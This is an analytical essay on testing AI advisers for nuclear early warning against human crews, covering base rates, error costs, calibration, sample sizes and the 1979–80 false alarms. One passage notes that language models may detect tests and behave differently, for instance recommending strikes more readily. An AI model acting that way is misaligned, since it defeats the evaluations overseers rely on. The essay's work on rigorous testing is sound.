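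The percentage of correct judgements is a bad measure. With the same numbers, this assessor judges 99.9 per cent of events correctly, but a program that never raises the alarm judges 99.999 per cent correctly.

Dual phenomenology relies on a second sensor, which helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If two sensors each have the error rates above and staff raise the alarm only when both detect an attack, the alarm is correct about 91 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, that figure drops to about 9 per cent. The simulated attack data behind the November 1979 false alarm was a shared source of error, and an AI program that interprets both satellite and radar data could become another.

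In a 1987 analysis summarised in Hayes's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2018), Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, described conflicting sensor data as normal in the warning system. He thought adding too many sensors could make both false alarms and misses more likely, because staff would have more contradictions to resolve. AI might help if it could resolve these contradictions quickly and correctly.

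The base rate matters as much as the quality of the assessor. With the same 99 per cent hit rate and 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, a flag can mean very different things:

| Share of assessed events that are attacks | Chance that a flag means an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row applies. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them. The base rate also depends on what counts as an event. Hayes's 2026 analysis cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base. At 20 a shift and two shifts a day, operators would see 100,000 launches in about seven years, so a base rate of 1 in 100,000 launches would mean an attack about every seven years. The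 true peacetime rate is presumably much lower. The base rate could also be very different if analysts counted only the alerts serious enough to reach a threat assessment conference. NORAD's published Cold War figures show six of these.

An attack is more likely in a severe crisis, so it can be reasonable to believe an alarm that one would dismiss on a quiet day. But the error rates may change too. Operators at the overseas warning units must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but in a crisis the site commander may let them release it with one, which saves time but removes a check against accidental reports.

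### When people make one mistake and AI makes the other

Now suppose that people have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent, while an AI system has rates of 0.2 per cent and 1 per cent. With one attack in 100,000 events, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 200 |
| Misses | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On average, the AI raises 100 more false alarms and has 0.04 fewer misses. It is better only if a miss is more than 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm (100 ÷ 0.04). If attacks are ten times rarer, that threshold rises to 25,000. Two governments could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about which assessor is more reliable, because they differ on how rare attacks are or how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

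The developers can change the AI's threshold, which may solve this problem. The next table extends the example. If the evidence follows standard bell curves, people have a d′ of about 4.7 and the AI has a d′ of about 5.2.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks people catch | Attacks the AI catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.2% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 0.01% | 84.5% | 93.1% |

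On this assumption, the AI is better at every threshold. If its developers set it to raise no more false alarms than people do, it would miss about a third as many attacks. The earlier comparison was ambiguous only because it used one threshold for each. Real evidence may not follow bell curves, especially at such extreme rates, and people can do better at one threshold and the AI at another. A fair test should compare them at several thresholds.

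### What a miss costs, and who decides

Even with the whole curve, somebody has to choose a threshold. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply a standard rule for doing this. It says to act only if the evidence is sufficiently more likely to appear during an attack than without one. The required ratio is:

*(cost of acting wrongly × chance of no attack) ÷ (cost of failing to act × chance of an attack)*

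Suppose attacks make up 1 in 100,000 events, and failing to act in an attack is 2,500 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. To justify acting, the evidence then has to be 40 times more likely to appear in an attack than otherwise. If the two errors are equally bad, it has to be about 100,000 times more likely. For the assessor in the Bayes example, this ratio is 990, which is enough in the first case but far too low in the second.

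Standley and colleagues, who worked at the US National Defense University, estimated the chance and severity of an attack on NATO from wars fought between 1816 and 2007. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launching on warning if the resulting retaliation could be of any size. Acting could be rational if the sensors established a maximum death toll, for example by confirming that only ten missiles were on their way. Their exact thresholds deserve little trust because they extrapolate from conventional wars to nuclear ones. The general result is more convincing, because a mistaken launch could cause the war the warning system exists to prevent.

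The right ratio depends on what people do after an alarm. If they only wake a duty officer or check another radar, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a miss could easily be more than 2,500 times worse. Sending up bombers is more expensive and may alarm the enemy, but commanders can recall the bombers. Launching missiles is irreversible. The AI in the example could be better than people at deciding when to wake the duty officer, but dangerous if it replaced them in deciding whether to tell the president that an attack is certain.

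The harm from a miss also depends on which forces would survive. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, running each scenario 10,000 times. They assumed every Russian weapon worked perfectly. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with every ballistic missile Russia had deployed. The United States would also keep about 1,000 warheads on submarines. Russia would have emptied its own silos, so many of the targets for American silo missiles would be gone.

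Montoya and Kemp point out that launching early does not stop warheads already in flight. Missing an attack therefore adds only the harm caused by the lack of warning, such as the loss of silo missiles or of the president's chance to reach safety. They argue that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so being ready to launch on warning makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. This argument may be too simple, since an early launch might destroy some Russian weapons before they were fired, and people who favour launch on warning think it strengthens deterrence. Still, surviving forces make a miss much less harmful and so justify a higher threshold for launching. A country with a small arsenal that one attack could destroy would risk more by waiting.

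No government seems to have published a ratio. McDonnell complained that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review called for forces ready to launch promptly but never compared the risk of a surprise attack with the risk of a mistaken launch. Many people set the ratio without stating it, including engineers who choose an alarm threshold and officers who decide what "medium confidence" means. An analyst who sees worrying signals must choose between alerting a leader now and waiting for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this choice as depending on the analyst's perception of preferences as well as on the probabilities.

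AI could make the ratio easier to inspect, because developers could write it down and a president could approve it. It could also hide the ratio in a technical setting that no elected official sees. Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, warned in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* against decision aids biased towards fighting a war. He worried that such aids might concentrate on how many weapons each side would have left. He wanted them also to show the devastation, and how the advice would change if the attack were less certain.

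### Whether the stated probability is right

A president needs to know what an adviser's stated confidence means. An adviser is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance occur. A well-calibrated adviser may still be unable to tell attacks from harmless events. If 1 in 100,000 events were an attack, a program that gave every event that probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a warning.

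Poor calibration can make a program far more dangerous without changing its error rates. Two programs might flag exactly the same events, but one reports a 1 per cent chance of attack and recommends checking the radar, while the other reports 99 per cent because it catches 99 per cent of attacks. The second program reports the chance of a flag given an attack, when the president needs the chance of an attack given a flag. The programs would score the same on hits and false alarms, but a president would be much more likely to launch on the advice of the second.

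Developers could create this problem without noticing. They would have to train a warning program largely on simulated attacks, and they might make half of the training examples attacks so that it had enough to learn from. The flag in the Bayes example would then be right 99.9 per cent of the time in the training set, but only 1 per cent of the time in peacetime use, if 1 event in 100,000 were an attack. Developers could easily correct for this if they knew the real base rate, but they don't. And a program corrected for peacetime could greatly underestimate the chance of an attack in a crisis. A crisis could also involve kinds of events that the program had never processed, which is why Scharre, in the debate that Breaking Defense covered, distrusted a good peacetime record.

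People are often poorly calibrated too, and vague language makes this hard to detect. McClelland noted that published US intelligence estimates relied heavily on words such as "could", so nobody can mark them as right or wrong. He contrasted them with an experiment in which Dutch weather forecasters gave numerical probabilities. After a year the forecasters learned that they had been forecasting events too often, and their accuracy improved markedly over the next year. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. A nuclear warning officer can get similar feedback on ordinary launches, but not on attacks.

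### Choices with no agreed right answer

A choice to retaliate, threaten or wait depends partly on values, so there may never be a right answer to judge it against. This makes testing hard because, as Lin observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, people can recognise bad outputs only if they have some ground truth to compare them with.

Davis thinks the United States could reasonably wait many hours before responding to a surprise nuclear attack, and that launching under attack should never be the default. A test based on this view would mark a recommendation to launch within minutes as a mistake, but someone who thinks prompt launch strengthens deterrence might mark it as correct. Official policy doesn't settle the matter, because some of its vagueness was deliberate. According to the National Security Archive, Cold War policy was to avoid relying on launch on warning while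 leaving Soviet planners very unsure how the United States would respond.

A good outcome doesn't show that a decision was sound. During a NATO exercise in 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the American general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising US readiness in response. No war followed. A later official review, which Sankaran quotes, called his recommendation "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots would get full marks on a test that scored outcomes, but not on one that scored how well he understood the situation.

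Test designers often have to use a substitute for the right answer. If they ask experts what they would do, the test measures agreement with those experts. If 60 per cent of the experts would wait and 40 per cent would retaliate, an AI system that always sides with the majority still disagrees with two experts in five. If designers count every recommendation to use nuclear weapons as an error, they measure restraint, and a program that always advised waiting would get a perfect score. A government may well want restraint from an adviser, but calling it accuracy hides a policy choice. This matters when interpreting tests of language models, such as the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark.

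Testers can check some parts of the advice. They can see whether the adviser got the facts right, left out an available option or changed its recommendation when they reworded the question. They can also give it a president's stated priorities and check whether its recommendation follows from them. An adviser could pass all these tests and still recommend a strike that a president with different priorities would consider unforgivable.

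## How many test cases it would take to show that AI is better

Suppose a government has agreed how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and has collected cases with known right answers. It can give the cases to people and to an AI system and count the mistakes each makes. The number of cases it needs depends on how rare the mistakes are and how small a difference it wants to detect.

### What a record without failures shows

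Call the chance of failure in each case *p*, and assume that the cases are independent, so that failing one does not make failing another more likely. The chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

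*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths in keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of death is below 1 in 100.

To show that an AI system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a government would need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs. Some analysts have proposed a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for the risk of a mistaken launch. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million system-years without a mistaken launch (one system running for one year is one system-year). The world has gone about 80 years without a mistaken nuclear launch, which shows only that the risk was below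 about 3.7 per cent a year, assuming it stayed constant.

Even 3,000 cases are too few if they resemble one another. Test designers might write 50 scenarios and make 60 versions of each by changing the countries, dates and numbers of missiles. If the system gets either all 60 versions of a scenario right or all 60 wrong, the 3,000 cases count as only 50, and the upper limit on the error rate is 6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a way for assessors to allow for tests that are not independent.

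### Why "slightly better" is the hardest claim to show

Comparing AI with people requires measuring both. If *p₁* is the human error rate and *p₂* the AI's, the standard formula for the number of cases on each side is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5 per cent test, which wrongly finds a difference 5 per cent of the time if people and AI are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if the error rates really are *p₁* and *p₂*.

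| Human error rate | AI error rate | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | about 1,050 |
| 1% | 0.9% | about 148,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | about 1.5 million |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases. A government could confirm a tenfold improvement with a fairly modest experiment, but confirming a 10 per cent improvement would take well over a hundred times as many cases. Supporters who say that AI only has to be slightly better than people are therefore setting a standard that would take a very large number of test cases to check, even though it is easy to meet.

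In both of the 10 per cent comparisons, people would have to make about 1,500 mistakes during the test for the improvement to be detectable, and that number stays about the same however rare mistakes are. NORAD's Cold War figures show only six threat assessment conferences.

A government would also have to test false alarms and misses separately. In the earlier example, people missed 5 per cent of attacks and the AI missed 1 per cent. Testers could detect a gap that large with about 280 attacks each for the people and the AI, but they would have to simulate all of them.

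People are also slow to test. If a warning crew spends ten minutes on each case, 148,000 cases would take one crew about 12 years of full-time work, and 1.5 million would take more than 120. A government with enough crews could finish the smaller test in a year, but those crews would have to be good enough to represent the people who do the job now.

### What engineers found with aircraft and cars

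Engineers have already met this problem in systems such as flight-control software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system that could have no more than a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. If engineers tested one copy, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

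Testing would still take too long even if bugs were fixed as they were found. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program would reach the target after about 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures.

They found an exception for software that receives few inputs and runs quickly. If a system with the same reliability target gets one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days. Flight control doesn't qualify, because it may process ten inputs a second, but a nuclear adviser may be closer to the exception. If it has to assess one serious alert a year, the 30 million system-years become 30 million cases, which a program taking a tenth of a second per case could finish in five weeks.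 A language model that takes a minute per case would need 57 years, but 1,000 copies could do the work in three weeks.

Computing time may not be the main obstacle. Butler and Finelli noted that testers must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. For this test, somebody would have to write 30 million realistic nuclear crisis scenarios and judge the answer to each.

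Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They calculated that an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing. Looking back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but the results were only as trustworthy as the test set-up and the answer key. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show,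 saying that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

They also point out in their 1993 article that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk where people are known to fail often, as in some kinds of surgery. If nuclear warning crews turned out to be wrong in 1 case in 10, a few hundred test cases could be enough to show that a good AI system is better. The argument for AI is therefore easiest to prove if human performance is poor, but nobody outside government knows whether it is.

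Human performance is much better measured in driving than in nuclear crises. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated, in line with the rule of three, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. The same fleet would take about 500 years (11 billion miles) to show a 20 per cent improvement, and nearly 10,000 years (215 billion miles) to show a 5 per cent improvement.

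These figures are optimistic because they were calculated as if the human death rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that one year's deaths give only an estimate of the rate, which had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Both problems would affect a comparison with nuclear warning crews, whose error rate is unmeasured and may change as their sensors and training improve.

Car makers can partly avoid the problem by studying less serious events. Showing a 20 per cent reduction in reported crashes takes 65 million miles of driving, under 1 per cent of the distance needed to show the same reduction in deaths. A test of nuclear decision support could likewise count small mistakes, such as misidentifying a missile or overlooking a report. Researchers would then need evidence that whoever makes fewer small mistakes also makes fewer catastrophic ones. That seems plausible for people, but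 an AI system could be excellent at routine work and still make a rare, very serious mistake.

A weaker claim takes fewer test cases to support. Kalra and Paddock mention tests of "non-inferiority", which check only that a new system is not worse by more than a chosen margin. If people and AI both fail in 1 per cent of cases, about 4,900 cases for each would usually be enough to show that the AI's failure rate is below 1.5 per cent. This could justify using AI for some other benefit, such as speed, but it wouldn't show that AI makes fewer mistakes.

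### Giving credit for other evidence

A government would know something about an AI system before testing it, such as how developers built it and how similar systems had performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. But the assessor normally has to supply a complete prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing. When a system has failed rarely or never, a poorly justified prior can determine the conclusion.

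Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate meets the engineering goal". It then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. After *n* cases without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below a limit *p* is at least:

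*θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

Here *ε* is the engineering goal, which must be stricter than *p*, and *θ* is the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the system meets that goal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to driverless cars. An assessor who started 90 per cent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that they were at least as safe as people, and one who started 10 per cent confident would need 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

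The reduction in testing is similar for an AI adviser. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 cases and the goal is 1 in 100,000. If the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the adviser meets the goal, the number of failure-free cases needed falls from about 3,000 to about 750, but at 10 per cent confidence it rises to about 5,200.

The result then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that stops the car if the learned software fails. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. A nuclear adviser has no obvious equivalent, because waiting can also be a mistake. The method also requires far more evidence once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles of driving, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

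*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extended the method to software that raises alarms. It found that even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims if the log records failures without distinguishing false alarms from misses. A single accuracy score for a nuclear adviser would also omit that distinction.

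*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits may also mislead people who use them in later calculations. For example, an AI system that passes 300 cases without a failure has an upper limit of 1 per cent on its error rate. If people fail in 0.5 per cent of cases, a government that treated this limit as the AI's actual error rate would conclude that the AI fails twice as often as people.

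### Why simulated cases may not stand in for a crisis

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet in real use. Scharre's point that there has been no nuclear war to supply training data also applies to test data. Test designers have to invent the attacks, and they would probably rely on the same intelligence and theories about the enemy as the developers who trained the system. If those theories are wrong, the system could score well because its training and the test contain the same errors.

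*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational military models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Probasco and colleagues have more confidence in predictions such as where a ballistic missile will land. They point out that software trained to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs, and that programs predicting shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. A nuclear crisis could change the behaviour of armed forces at least as much. In the debate covered by Breaking Defense, Scharre noted that self-driving cars had performed very well in some settings and then suddenly hit parked fire engines and concrete barriers.

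An average can hide this kind of failure. If crises make up 1 in 1,000 cases and a system gets half of them wrong, they add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate. *CUBICS (2026)* is a method for estimating failure rates separately for each kind of situation. It would reveal the weakness if there were enough crisis cases to test, but 3,000 successes in peacetime are not evidence of how often the system fails in a crisis.

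Adversaries make the sample even less representative. The statistics apply to failures that happen by chance, but an enemy can search for inputs that cause failures. A program that fails on 1 input in 10 million would pass most tests, yet an enemy who found that input could use it every time. An enemy who learned how the system had been tested could also avoid doing anything that resembled the test.

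Developers may replace the model before testing ends. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far an old version's record could count towards a new one's. If the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old version did. This is because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version's design, but has only a fairly weak belief that the new one is no worse.

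A government could avoid this by keeping a tested model for many years. The American nuclear command system used floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense, so its operators are used to old technology. But an old model would lack information about newer weapons unless somebody retrained it, and retraining would create a new version.

Finally, some language models can detect that a scenario is a test, and they may behave differently as a result. A model might be more cautious in an obvious exercise than in a real crisis, or more likely to recommend a strike because nobody would die. People may also behave differently in an exercise, since a crew usually knows that the missiles are not real. We have no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size, so a comparison between people and AI could be wrong even if both took the same test.

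### Designs that need fewer cases

Giving people and AI the same cases can reduce the number needed. Suppose that people get 100 of every 10,000 cases wrong and AI gets 90 wrong, and that 80 of these mistakes are on the same cases. That leaves 20 cases that only people get wrong and 10 that only AI gets wrong, and only these 30 help to show which is better. Leaving out the shared mistakes removes much of the random variation, so the test needs about 23,500 cases, given to both, instead of about 148,000 for each. If the mistakes overlap only by chance, the test still needs about 148,000 cases, though people and AI can share them.

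Testing AI and people on the same cases removes the risk that one side gets easier ones. This design saves the most test cases when AI makes the same mistakes as people, which is also when AI is least useful as a check on them. It does not show that the cases resemble a crisis, or that an officer would use the AI's advice well.

Testers can also include far more hard cases than operators normally meet. Suppose that 1 per cent of real cases are hard, that people get half of these wrong, and that AI gets 45 per cent wrong. If neither makes mistakes on easy cases, the overall error rates are 0.5 and 0.45 per cent. Detecting the difference would take about 297,000 cases each for people and AI if the cases came in their usual mix, but only about 1,560 each if all were hard. Testers then weight the results to reflect how common hard cases are. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and engineers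 already use it to test driverless cars on rare, dangerous situations.

AI may fail on cases that people find easy. In this example, if AI also got 0.1 per cent of easy cases wrong, its overall error rate would be about 0.55 per cent, which is worse than people's. A test of only hard cases would not detect this. Testers would need about 6,000 easy cases without a failure to rule out an error rate on easy cases high enough to cancel the AI's advantage. They would also need to know how common hard cases are in a crisis, which they could only guess.

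In stress tests, experts deliberately try to make a system fail. These tests are good at finding faults, and one serious failure may be enough to reject a system. But Littlewood and Strigini considered stress testing much better for debugging software than for measuring its reliability, because stress is hard to define for software and engineers do not clearly understand its effects. If experts find nothing in a month, the system may be safe, or they may not have thought of the right attack.

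Running the AI beside human operators would solve part of the realism problem. The AI would receive the same live data as the crew and record its judgements, but nobody would see them until later. The highest rate Hayes cites for Buckley is 20 missiles a shift. At that rate, two shifts a day would supply about 14,600 launches a year, and collecting 148,000 would take about ten years. If people and AI made as many of the same mistakes as in the paired example, 23,500 launches would be enough, and the test would take about 19 months.

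Running the AI silently also keeps its advice from changing the events that testers use to judge it. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem with a car's safety monitor. If the monitor applies the brakes and nothing bad happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. With a silent AI, testers have to do this only where the human operators acted. But the test could not measure how often the AI misses an attack, because peacetime launches contain no attacks. It also could not show how officers would behave once they could see the advice.

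*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes that car companies release cars whose expected safety is acceptable, even though the true level is uncertain, and then use feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. A government could do this with software that tracks test launches, but not with advice on retaliation, because the feedback would come from nuclear crises.

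A mathematical proof can cover more cases than any test. Engineers might prove that a program never reports an attack with high confidence unless both satellites and radars have detected missiles. The proof would hold for every possible input, including any an enemy might choose. However, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. A training tape like the one that caused the 1979 false alarm could still lead the program to report an attack, without breaking the rule, if the tape simulated data from both kinds of sensor.

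DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a $25 million programme to find out whether "mathematical guarantees" of AI reliability are possible in military scenarios, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025). Such guarantees could be very useful for a well-defined task like tracking a missile. For broader advice, somebody would first have to define a good answer mathematically. A statistical guarantee would also normally require future cases to resemble those already measured, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a crisis.

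Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, addresses decisions that have no agreed right answer. Probasco and colleagues say it aims to help people with medical triage in emergencies, where experienced doctors may disagree about whom to treat first. Its researchers compare an algorithm's choices with those of trusted human decision-makers. A similar test could show whether a nuclear AI adviser weighs risks as a particular president would, and it might need far fewer cases than a test for rare failures. But it could not show that the AI is better than the people it is compared with, because the AI would score lower whenever it departed from their judgement, even when it was right.

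## The record of nuclear false alarms

Analysts can draw some test cases from real false alarms. People have dealt with thousands of them, and nobody has launched a missile because of one. The best public figures cover January 1979 to June 1980, when American warning computers failed several times and Congress wanted to know why.

### How many alarms there were

Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 article in the *Harvard Crimson*, counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in that period, 148 more over possible attacks, and five threat assessment conferences. The definitive figures come from two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, and they are slightly different:

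| Type of conference | Who takes part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at four command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | The same duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

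The four command posts belonged to NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland. Routine conferences were frequent because the infrared satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, also picked up other sources of heat. Officers also held one whenever a change to a sensor might produce odd readings. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat to North America, a threat assessment conference followed, and forces began taking steps to survive an attack. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

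The senators' figures for possible threats add up to 147, not 148. Their count of five threat assessment conferences is probably one too high. GAO, Congress's auditor, also lists five in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) because it includes an alarm on 6 June 1980. But according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers kept the alarm from reaching the level of a threat assessment conference.

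In June 1978, William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, noted that a computer mistake in a radar system had just caused the third threat assessment call of the year (*Daily Report Item*, 1978). Those three calls raise the total from four to at least seven in two and a half years. NORAD's published Cold War total of six must be too low, unless it uses a narrower definition.

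How far up the chain of command an alarm went also depended on the officer handling it. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land off the coast. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought the defence secretary and the national security adviser into the call. The officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attributed the signal to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, however, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that this explanation looked less probable, partly because the software should have been able to tell such objects from missiles.

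### The Moon and the test data

In October 1960 an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. People quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The radar had detected a real object, but the system misinterpreted the echo because its designers had not allowed for the Moon.

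On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way to the United States. The missiles were part of a simulated attack that had got into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive, the data came from software that NORAD was using to test its computers, and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. The Archive therefore rejects as a distortion the usual story, which Lin repeats, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. Four months later NORAD's commander reported, in a letter at the Archive, that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD's superiors had also made an earlier error when they refused, for lack of money, its request for a separate test computer.

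People caught the mistake by comparing the screens with the sensors, as Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, their officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, took off during the alarm.

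Accounts conflict over what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that none had gone on higher alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing in secret within two weeks of the event and probably had the best information, but he also had a reason to reassure the president. The more alarming version dates back to at least 1981, when Phillips reported that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos had received an alert.

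### The faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and showed no missiles, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else.

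Bomber crews were starting their engines within about two minutes. By then the officers had good reasons to doubt the data. Hart and Goldwater list three: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

People diagnosed the fault correctly but were slow to stop the procedures it had started, and the alert went on for more than half an hour. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

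The same fault had put false missiles on two screens for six seconds on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers installed software to catch a repeat. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the software did not immediately recognise the error when it recurred on 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines again. A machine failed in these incidents, but people had designed a test message that one bad chip could turn into a warning of attack. GAO blamed the false warnings on a lack of software to check outgoing messages.

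It is uncertain how close these alarms came to reaching the president. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm, but the time of the first call fits the June one, which began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington. If the story is accurate, duty officers could doubt an alarm within minutes while the president's adviser was still preparing for war.

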